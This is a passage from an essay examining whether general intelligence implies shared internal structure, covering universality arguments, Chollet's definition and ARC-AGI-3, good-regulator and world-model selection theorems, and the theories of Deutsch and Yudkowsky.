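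Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because its time, memory and attention are limited. They say this holds even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious.

A rough calculation supports them. Consider tasks in which a system receives sixty on/off signals and must answer yes or no. The signals can form about 10^18 patterns, and each task fixes an answer for every pattern, so there are about 2^(10^18) possible tasks. If a brain holds 10^15 bits, as Tipler assumed, it has at most 2^(10^15) possible states and can represent at most that many tasks, a vanishingly small share of the total.

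The calculation shows that no brain or computer of realistic size is general in the sense that it can master every function. But nearly all of those functions have no pattern, and the only way to master one is to memorise something like 10^18 unrelated answers. Few people would count being unable to do that as a gap in their intelligence. Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because it is full of patterns and people care about it, yet they still play it far worse than machines.

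Hassabis's claim about Turing machines is plausible for a person with unlimited paper and patience, but it establishes less than he wants. 4gravitons had pointed out two months earlier that existing computers already have this kind of generality, so it can't be what AI researchers are looking for. Also, a universal machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the program from examples, and we can't infer from universality how it will do this or how long it will take. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is more persuasive. Our ancestors didn't have to design aircraft, so human abilities clearly extend far beyond the tasks that shaped the brain.

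Two universal machines can have quite different designs, so Hassabis's argument doesn't settle whether intelligences share a common structure. LeCun's argument doesn't settle it either, though his side does propose something like a common structure. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system needs strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly, and they recommend world models, which hold the information a system needs to predict the effects of its actions. They present this as a natural consequence of valuing adaptability, but don't claim to have proved it.

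They also argue that a system which spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. That would be true if every task needed separate effort. But a child who learns to add in columns can do infinitely many sums, because they all work the same way. How many tasks one system can handle therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

### One test for every kind of subject

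Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. José Hernández-Orallo had already devised a related but more practical test, the C-Test, which uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. An easier item is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, where the next letter is d. Each item's difficulty is computable because the formula for it counts the running time of the program that generates the sequence as well as the program's length. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that the C-Test is passive, since the person or program taking it only observes a pattern and never has to act on anything.

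A test for people, animals and machines also needs an interface that suits each of them. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) mention Kate Allatt, whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. This discovery gave her a way to show her intelligence but didn't change it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a universal test should keep the task the same for every subject and change only the interface, without giving away or hiding any information about the task. They also conclude that such a test must be adaptive. In one design, for instance, the exercises become more complex and the pace changes depending on how well the subject is doing.

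Researchers tried a prototype on people and some fairly simple learning programs, giving both the same exercises through different interfaces. The people did not clearly do better than the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list possible reasons, including that the patterns were too simple, that the prototype didn't adapt to the subject and that nothing in it required social behaviour. They conclude that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly.

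They could reject it only because they already had an idea of intelligence that didn't come from its scores. A supporter of the deflationary claim could fairly reply that this idea came from other behaviour, such as all the other things people can do that those programs can't. But the supporter would then have to say which behaviour counts and why.

A test that works well for people can fail for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a good score on one suggests ability elsewhere. Legg and Hutter point out that this inference assumes the person isn't just a collection of special procedures for answering IQ questions, which a program might be.

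### Chollet's definition

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that allows for such cases. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts, such as built-in knowledge. Experience is the practice or data it has had, and generalising is harder the more the new tasks differ from that experience.

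Suppose three players are equally good at a new card game. The first learned it in twenty hands, the second needed twenty million, and the third is a program whose author wrote the winning strategy into it. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent than the second if they started with similar knowledge. By the same definition, the program and Block's lookup table have shown no intelligence, because their authors did the learning.

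Chollet's definition differs from Υ, which gives two agents the same score whenever they behave the same way. To apply his definition, we have to know what a system started with and what experience it has had, and we can't learn either from its answers. But the definition doesn't describe the mechanism that makes a system efficient, so two equally efficient learners could still work differently.

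It is also hard to apply exactly, because nobody knows how to measure the knowledge that evolution has built into a newborn, or how to compare it with what a language model has learned from billions of pages of text. Goldfeder and colleagues object to Chollet's view that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about the word "general".

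### What ARC-AGI-3 scores show

The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's definition. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, a system plays small interactive games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

A high score is good evidence that a system can work out unfamiliar games. If the games were new to it, a table of stored moves is a poor explanation for its success.

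A system's score across many games doesn't by itself show how the system is organised. One system could reach a given score by building a model of each game and planning with it, another by trying moves systematically and remembering which ones worked, and a third by recognising that the games resemble some in its training data. Researchers could try to distinguish these methods by changing a rule halfway through a game, or by examining what the system stores while it plays.

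## What reliable success requires inside an agent

Several methods could earn a high score in one game, but perhaps far fewer could succeed across a wide range of tasks. Some theorems show that an agent that succeeds must have a particular feature. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, calls these selection theorems, because they describe the agents that selection would favour. The selection need not be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of an AI researcher who keeps some designs and scraps others, and of market traders who thrive or go bankrupt.

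If a theorem like this covered every capable agent and showed something about how they all work, it would refute the deflationary claim for capable agents.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which act to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. They hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis because they saw the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival.

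Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse. The weather is cold, mild or hot, and the gardener can turn on a heater, do nothing or open the vents. The weather and the gardener's action determine the temperature inside. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state of the system to one action. In the greenhouse, the gardener might turn on the heater in cold weather, do nothing in mild weather and open the vents in hot weather.

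The first step of the proof shows that an optimal gardener gets only one temperature in each kind of weather. If the gardener heats the greenhouse on some cold days but not on others, it is sometimes at 20 degrees and sometimes at 5. When 20 degrees is the more common temperature over the whole year, heating on every cold day makes the temperatures less spread out and lowers the entropy. The same reasoning applies to mild and hot days. The gardener might still have two equally good heaters, and tossing a coin to choose between them would also be optimal. The second step is to always use the same heater, which leaves one action for each kind of weather.

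In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. It pairs situations with actions, and it needn't include information about what the actions do or what the weather will do next. Block's lookup table would qualify. The mapping can even be constant. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees by itself, an optimal gardener can respond to all weather by doing nothing. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a different version, in which every good regulator has a model but the model may be trivial.

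Another problem is that low entropy only means the outcome is steady, so by this measure a gardener who keeps the greenhouse at exactly 2 degrees and kills the tomatoes is as successful as one who keeps it at 20. Conant and Ashby also admitted that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, like the gardener with the coin. The gardener always knows the weather, whereas real regulators often have to guess. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge, but its conclusion is still about a rule for choosing actions.

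### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth wrote in the 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He replaced low entropy with expected utility, so that some outcomes could be better than others, and he allowed for imperfect knowledge. His most important change was to have the regulator see some evidence, store whatever it will need, and only then learn its goal.

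Suppose a player gets clues about whether a coin is in a red box or a blue one, writes a note and hands the clues back. Someone then offers the player a ticket that pays £1 if the coin is in the red box. The ticket costs 70p, which the player didn't know when writing the note. It is worth buying if the clues made the red box 80 per cent likely, but not if they made it 60 per cent likely. A player who wrote the same note in both cases would make the same decision in both, and would be wrong in one of them.

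The argument works for any two different probabilities, because there is always a price between them. So if the price could be anything, a player who never makes a mistake has to write a note that determines the exact probability. With more than two boxes, the note has to determine the probability of each one. The shortest note that lets the player avoid every mistake contains only this information.

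This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and it concerns the agent's memory, which is part of its internal organisation. But the theorem requires the agent to be optimal for a very wide range of goals, and at some point to have lost the evidence without yet knowing the goal. The player could also copy out all the clues and work out the probability later. That note would be longer but just as good, so the theorem doesn't determine what form the information takes.

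### Agents that cope with change

A barometer usually falls before rain, so an agent could do well by carrying an umbrella whenever the reading is low. That works until someone starts turning the needle by hand. To cope, the agent needs to treat the reading as a sign of rain rather than a cause of it. A causal model records which things affect which, so the agent can use it to predict what will happen when someone interferes.

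Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent keeps its regret low after each of a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. Regret is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

The proof gradually varies a change to the agent's environment and finds the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. A machine makes it rain on some proportion of days, whatever the weather would have been, and the agent knows the proportion. If the natural chance of rain is 20 per cent, the total chance reaches 50 per cent when the machine runs on 37.5 per cent of days, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. A good agent starts carrying the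 umbrella at that point. An observer who sees the switch can calculate that the natural chance of rain is 20 per cent, and can use other changes to find out which variables affect which.

The required set of changes is very large, and few agents have faced anything like it. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables it has to model, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella and the weather stays the same either way. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that changes the world step by step.

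### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that do change the world. In this setting, the world has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from, and never chooses at random. A world model is an estimate of all the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

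A goal is a series of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest series. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of any such agent determine each probability p to within

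√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate improves as the agent gets more reliable or can handle deeper goals. It doesn't matter how anyone built or trained the agent.

To see how the proof works, suppose that a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a robot has to push it ten times. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to a run in which the door opens at most k times, and the right button to a run in which it opens more than k times. The robot can't affect the door, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome:

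| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A robot with a failure rate of zero switches to the left button when k reaches 7. An observer who knows nothing about the door can divide 7 by 10, the number of pushes, and get 0.7. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole world model.

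The estimate is exactly right here, partly by luck. The goal has a depth of 21, one step for the button and two for each push, so by the formula, the error could be up to about 0.145. A perfect robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. Richens and colleagues also give a slightly different algorithm that subtracts half a success before dividing, which would give an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the maximum error falls to about 0.046.

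We learn less from a less reliable robot. If its failure rate is 0.5, it only has to do half as well as is possible, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, and the formula allows an error of about 0.205.

The bets can be simpler than this. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, compares runs of successes with runs of failures. The chance that the door opens on all of the next three pushes is 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance that it fails on the next one. For four pushes, the chance is 0.240, which is lower. An observer can tell from those two choices alone that the probability of the door opening on a given push is between about 0.682 and 0.725.

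Richens and colleagues tried a similar method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned about the world from 500 to 10,000 random actions. The recovered probabilities were wrong by an average of 0.171 for the least experienced agents, with goals up to depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced, with goals up to depth 200. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which would make the theorem's guarantee worthless, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate.

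This is good evidence that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, since the method had no access to the model itself. But Richens and colleagues had built a model of the world into each agent and made the agent plan with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent built some other way would have one.

### Agents that the theorem leaves out

An agent that only cares about the next step needs no world model. To choose which of two doors to push, it only needs to know which is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices in one-step tasks can be consistent with any probabilities. For example, if every action has the same effect, every choice is equally good, and we can't infer the probabilities from what the agent chooses.

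An agent may also know very little about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the formula for goals of depth 21 allows an error of about 0.01, which is ten times the true probability.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, but only if their failure rate is below a half. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide which button to press. Its chance of success is a half, whatever the door is like. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the robot always does at least half as well as possible, yet an observer can learn nothing from its choices.

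Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Oddly, such an agent might see the same thing in every state and achieve its goal without ever finding out, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and not to what the agent observes. He concedes that if the goals referred to observations, even a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world. He adds that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because the proof lets them wander at random for as long as they like.

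It isn't clear which real intelligences the theorem covers. Nobody can give a crow the goal of opening a door more than six times in ten. People can understand the goal, but many would misjudge the odds, and they would do worse on longer bets. The experiment suggests that the method can work even if an agent fails at some goals, but the evidence comes from only one small artificial world.

### Descriptions that fit

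Representation theorems start from consistency instead of success. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best known one. It shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then the person chooses as if they were assigning probabilities and utilities to outcomes and maximising expected utility.

To find the probability someone gives to rain, we could let them choose between betting on rain and betting that they'll draw a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls, with the same prize for either bet. We change the number of red balls until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. If that happens at 60 red balls, their probability of rain is 0.6. We can use similar bets to measure how much they value different outcomes.

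But the person might never have thought of a number, and 0.6 might be a terrible estimate if they live in a desert. Richens and colleagues point out that we might even be able to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem by recovering the world's actual probabilities, which an agent has to get roughly right to succeed. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth grants that a related result, in which an agent's goals take the form of several utilities instead of one, tells us very little about world models or internal architecture.

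Yudkowsky's claim about Bayesian structure is more ambitious, because he meant it to apply to the process that produces beliefs. In his 2008 essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, he argues that knowledge requires mutual information between a mind and its environment, meaning that the state of one is a guide to the state of the other. A mind can't get this without evidence. So if a mind reliably reaches true beliefs, something in it must be responding to evidence in at least a vaguely Bayesian way.

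Suppose one robot uses counting to estimate how often the stiff door opens. It adds one to the number of openings, adds two to the number of pushes, and divides the first total by the second. After 7 openings in 10 pushes, its estimate is 8/12, or about 0.67. A second robot starts with a long list of equally likely hypotheses about the door and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule after every push. If its list covers every possible probability of the door opening, it will always give the same estimate as the first robot. A Bayesian description therefore fits the first robot's estimates perfectly, even though that robot only counts and divides.

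Yudkowsky could reply that the counting has a Bayesian structure even if it doesn't look Bayesian. That is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker as an account of how minds work, because the claim then requires only that evidence move beliefs in roughly the right way, and many different mechanisms can do that. Bayes's rule also needs starting probabilities, and by the no-free-lunch theorem, no choice of them suits every possible world.

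### Is the model in the agent?

A similar objection applies to the 2025 theorem. The observer uses only the agent's choices, so two agents that always choose alike will yield the same model, however differently they work. If a shop lists every price with and without tax, a customer can work out the tax rate even though it isn't on the list. Perhaps the 0.7 likewise exists only in the observer's calculations. The theorem would then be about behaviour, and a supporter of the deflationary claim could accept it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* similarly treats its own notion of a model as part of a stance that an observer can choose to take towards a system.

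Richens and colleagues accept part of this. They say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning. They also reply that a network's policy is a function of its activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. If the policy encodes a world model, the activations must too.

This reply is right about information. Suppose there were a second world where the door opens on only 30 per cent of pushes. A perfect robot there would switch buttons at 3 instead of 7. If the robots in the two worlds were alike inside, they would press the same buttons, and at least one of them would often be wrong. So two successful robots must differ inside in a way that depends on their doors, whether or not anyone is watching them.

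It is even true of a lookup table. The table for the first world would list the right button for every k from 0 to 6 and the left button from 7 onwards, so it encodes the number 7. The information is in the table, although nothing in it looks like a probability.

Control theory has a more specific result of the same sort, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a car's cruise control reads only the speedometer and has to hold exactly 100 km/h, first on a flat road and then on a long, steady hill. The hill requires a different throttle setting, but the speedometer reads 100 in both cases, so something inside the controller must be different. Engineers usually design the controller to keep a running total of past errors, which builds up as the car slows at the bottom of the hill and then stays at the new level. A controller with no memory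 could not do the job, whatever its parts were. For more complicated systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes conditions under which engineers can build a regulator around an internal model, which is a weaker result than showing that they have to.

These arguments show that successful agents must hold certain information, but not how they organise it. One robot could store 0.7 as a single number that it uses for every task involving the door. Another could hold the same information in separate, unconnected tables, one for each task.

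An agent of modest size can't store a separate table entry for every goal when there are very many goals. The world in the experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so 2,000 probabilities describe it completely. But there are about ten trillion ways to choose ten states to visit in order, and about 10^26 ways to choose twenty. To achieve all those goals, an agent of modest size has to reuse what it stores, as a program that converses well does.

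The agent doesn't have to store the 2,000 probabilities. To visit states in order, with no time limit, it only needs a table of which action to take for each combination of current state and next destination. This table has 400 entries and contains no probabilities. The bets about the door require more than this, but nobody has proved that a compact agent must handle them by storing probabilities and planning with them.

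Researchers could test whether a particular robot uses one store of information for many tasks by changing what it has stored about the door and seeing which of its choices change. If the robot has a single record of how often the door opens, its choices should shift in every task where the door matters. If it has a separate table for each task, changing one table should affect only that task.

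## Theories of how general intelligence works

Selection theorems can show that a successful agent must hold certain information, but not how its mind works as a whole. David Deutsch and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each proposed an explanation. They disagree about a great deal, but both think universality leaves most of the question unanswered.

### Deutsch on guesses and criticism

Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version posted by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) argues from the universality of computation that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, because a computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone wants. But Deutsch thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at writing such a program than Turing would have been.

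Deutsch explained the gap in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist that Walker hosted around the end of 2023. A universal machine can run a program for speaking any language, but the program doesn't come with the machine, and someone has to create the knowledge that goes into it. Similarly, a library of every possible book would include one that explains how to cure cancer, but the library wouldn't help a doctor who didn't know which book that was.

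According to Deutsch, the ability to create new explanations sets a general intelligence apart. It does this by guessing and criticising its guesses, a process he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) gives the example of someone learning to make fire by watching another person cut a groove in wood and put dry kindling in it. The learner has to guess what each action is for, and most first guesses will be wrong. A learner who thought the groove was decoration, for example, would have to notice that this doesn't explain the kindling.

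Deutsch fully accepts the universality of computation, yet he thinks Popper's argument implies that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanations "in fundamentally the same way". This is close to the opposite of the claim that intelligences share nothing but their behaviour.

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he proposes that the criticism should favour explanations that are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. This is a bad explanation, because a story about some other quarrel between gods would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation, because it also accounts for the southern hemisphere having summer during the northern winter, and it would no longer work if its details were changed.

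Deutsch contrasts guessing with induction, the idea that people reach theories by extending the patterns they have observed. He had seen thousands of dates in years that began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when the first year beginning with 20 arrived. Some commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, thought this was unfair to induction. They argued that a system that had seen only those dates would wrongly predict another year beginning with 19, but one that had also learned how counting works would predict that 2000 follows 1999.

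Deutsch's later and better argument is that updating probabilities by Bayes's rule can only choose between explanations that have already been proposed. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, avoids this problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, but no computer can run it. Any system that runs on real hardware therefore needs another way to get its hypotheses.

### Why Deutsch distrusts tests

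Deutsch argues that nobody can define an AGI by saying which outputs should follow which inputs. Suppose you want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. To specify the program by its outputs, he says, you would have to list the acceptable explanations. You would then have already found them yourself, and the program would have nothing new to create.

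This goes too far. You can check that 89 × 97 is 8,633 without knowing the factors in advance, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that a program could likewise check proposed explanations against existing data. Deutsch could reply that fitting the data isn't enough, since the Persephone myth fits the Greek winter. That makes explanations harder to check than factors, but it's still possible to check them.

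His other complaint is about who sets the goal. A chess program searches for a win, and programmers have improved such programs by narrowing their search to the most promising moves. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play at all. A tester who counted wins would underrate it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to treat plausible language as a sign of intelligence in language models, because engineers optimise them to produce it. This is a good reason to be unimpressed by a model's small talk, but a weaker reason to dismiss its correct answer to a question that nobody had answered before.

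### Is creativity just search?

Deutsch doesn't say how a mind comes up with its guesses. One LessWrong commenter wrote that "Creativity is just search", possibly guided by experience with similar problems. Someone replied that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Another commenter compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

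How quickly guessing produces a good idea depends heavily on what guides the guesses. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10^30 possible strings of ten words. A program that examined a billion strings a second would need more than thirty trillion years to check them all, and nearly all of them would be gibberish. Someone who wonders why a lamp is flickering thinks of a loose wire almost at once. The program and the person are both guessing and criticising, so that description leaves out whatever makes the person so much faster.

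*Why no AGI?*, a 2015 post on the blog Conscious Entities, raises the same problem for Popper. There may be infinitely many hypotheses about any situation, and a thinker has to decide which to consider. The post answers that people simply recognise the good ones, and that no program could do this. It argues that a rule can only apply to things already recognised, so recognition can't itself depend on rules. But a vending machine accepts coins by their size and weight without first recognising them as coins. The chain of rules can end in something built in, as a commenter on the post suggested. The post therefore doesn't show that machines can't think, but its objection to Popper still stands.

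By 2019 Deutsch accepted calling the quest for understanding a search, as long as nobody assumed that it had a fixed objective. He thinks people create and revise their objectives as they go. In the conversation with Pinker, he imagined someone in 1900 who wanted as much electricity as possible by the year 2000. Nobody would have expected the answer to involve uranium, so a machine that could consider only ideas that seemed relevant in 1900 would never have invented nuclear power.

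Pinker accepted that the machine would need to be free to consider any idea, but asked why it should also be free to change its goals. Deutsch replied that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that choosing would require values it could revise. This doesn't quite answer Pinker, because a machine could keep changing its plans for making electricity while keeping the goal of making it.

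### Deutsch's theory and language models

Deutsch's theory excludes the weather, chess programs and apes. He thinks apes learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for. The theory therefore covers only one kind of intelligence, and it doesn't explain how a crow bends a wire into a hook. He intends it to apply to all minds, however they are built, but by his own account the only known case in which thought began is human evolution, so there is no second case to compare.

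The theory is an incomplete explanation. A researcher could look for criticism inside a system, but "creativity" mostly names the ability that needs explaining. The theory is also hard to test on people. A questioner on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch about people who can't manage much simpler tasks than explaining quantum computing. He replied that if 24 per cent of the population can't do something, the fault must be in their software, not their hardware. He may be right, but this lets him attribute a person's failure to what they have learned and a machine's failure to a lack of creativity.

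The theory makes one bold prediction, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Deutsch argued this in a talk, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. He told Pinker that ChatGPT was useful but not creative. Pinker disagreed and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He is right that novelty isn't enough to show creativity, though few people would learn anything from the calculator's number.

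Deutsch has since accepted a test for general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting in September 2025 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

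Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports a smaller achievement of the same sort. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for 60 years. The model came up with the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. A student who solves a problem set by a supervisor still creates something, which would answer Deutsch if he objected that Price chose the problem. In 2012, Deutsch's mark of general intelligence was creating new explanations, not choosing what to explain. The case makes it harder to argue that language models only rearrange what people already know, but it doesn't refute Deutsch, because a proof can be correct without explaining much.

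### Yudkowsky's five levels

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts. Many of these parts specialise in jobs inside the mind, as the heart does inside the body. The heart helps an animal hunt only indirectly, by supplying its body with oxygen, but removing it kills the animal rather than just slowing it down.

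He wrote that we already know the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes. But we can't learn how to build a mind from Turing's theory, any more than we can learn how to build a bicycle from quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and electrons. To build the bicycle, we would still have to know which atoms to use and where to put them. He called the search for one simple process behind all intelligence "physics envy".

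The bicycle is also a good counterexample to the inference from universality. People can build bicycles from steel, carbon or bamboo, but they all have wheels and a way to steer, which is why people can ride them.

Yudkowsky's five levels are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Suppose you have to get a sofa through a narrow door. The code level is whatever the mind runs on, such as nerve cells or a computer's instructions. Vision, a sensory modality, lets you picture the sofa and the door. Concepts such as "narrow" and "upright" pick out features of the picture, and a thought combines them, such as "the sofa might fit through the narrow door if it were upright". Deliberation is a series of thoughts, such as realising that an upright sofa would hit the ceiling light and then deciding to take the light down first.

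He also ranked the ways in which a mind's model can fit the world. At the lowest rank, the model only matches what the senses report, as when you see that the sofa is wider than the doorway. Next comes prediction, such as expecting the sofa to jam. Above that, you can use the model to choose between pushing and tilting the sofa by comparing the predicted results. At the top, you start from the result you want, a sofa in the next room, and work back to the actions that will produce it. Unlike the theorems about world models, which concern the information in the model, this ranking concerns what a mind can do with it.

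Yudkowsky argued from evolution that all humans have the same complex mental parts. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20 per cent of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Natural selection can therefore build a complicated organ only out of genes that nearly everyone has. This is a good reason to expect people to resemble one another, but it doesn't apply to an AI, which isn't born from a random mixture of its parents' genes. Yudkowsky also said that humans are not good examples of minds in general.

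### What language models put in doubt

Yudkowsky thought that neural networks and other standalone methods might be useful tools but couldn't replace the right set of parts, which he expected human designers to plan in advance. Engineers who build language models choose a network's general layout and training method, but they don't build one component for concepts and another for thoughts. If a language model has such parts, they mostly arose during training.

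He also thought that building a mind without senses was a bad idea, because researchers had tried it and failed. He admitted that this argument was too general, since they had also failed to build an intelligence that didn't walk on two legs. He relied mainly on the role he thought the senses play in human thinking. But Llama-3.1-405B, which handles only text, passed the Turing test when given a persona prompt. A system can evidently do a lot without eyes or ears, although the people who wrote its training text had both. A defender of the theory could also count text as a kind of sense.

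The upper levels have held up better. Nautilus credits recent successes in mathematics to newer models trained in reasoning. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which looks rather like deliberation.

Yudkowsky's theory explains more than Deutsch's because it describes what the parts do for one another. It also makes testable predictions. For instance, a mind that lost its concepts but kept its vision should still see a sofa but be unable to plan how to move it. The theory easily excludes storms and thermostats. Its weak point is that it may not hold for minds that are built differently, since Yudkowsky based most of it on a single species.

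### One idea or many parts

Deutsch ended *Creative Blocks* by arguing that the secret of AGI is fairly small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for doing it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought that only one idea might be missing. A LessWrong commenter pointed out the flaw in this argument. If intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees lack only D, a small genetic change could make a chimpanzee intelligent, but a programmer starting from nothing has to supply all four.

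Salamon and colleagues weighed the evidence for both sides. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was at one extreme. He joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The other extreme was the view that the mind is like a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

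Theory gives some support to McCarthy's side. Given unlimited data and infinite computing power, a program of fewer than a hundred lines of Python can learn to predict any source at least as well as any computable predictor. Hutter devised a general problem-solver that takes at most about five times as long as the best method anyone could prove to be fast, plus a fixed but impractically large delay. These results show that short programs can be extremely general, but not that they can be both general and fast.

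Salamon and colleagues saw some further support in brains for the view that intelligence may depend on a few general methods. If it does, adding more of the same circuits might increase it. If it instead consisted of thousands of unrelated tricks, no simple mutation could add much to it, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. The correlation is only rough, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's.

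Some of the evidence is mixed. People are much better at seeing and finding their way than at doing long sums in their heads, which suggests that specialized abilities evolve more easily than a general one. But people often handle abstract problems by picturing them, which suggests that specialized abilities can also be used to solve general problems. The evidence from human culture is mixed too. The scientific method made communities better at solving problems of all kinds, but so did a long accumulation of particular inventions such as potato farming and plastics.

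They concluded that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, and called it extremely preliminary. Language models have since strengthened the case for them in one way. Researchers have improved language models greatly by making similar designs larger and training them on more data, which would be surprising if every new ability needed its own technique.

But a simple recipe can have a very complicated result. Natural selection takes only a paragraph to describe, yet it produced brains, which are far too complicated to describe in one. Salamon and colleagues ask about simple principles without clearly separating the principles for making an intelligence from the principles by which it works. Language models are good evidence only about the principles for making one.

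Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put the sceptical case in a 2018 post called *Realism about rationality*. He thought intelligence was more like an organism's evolutionary fitness, which depends on many details of its body and surroundings, than like momentum, which physicists can define exactly.

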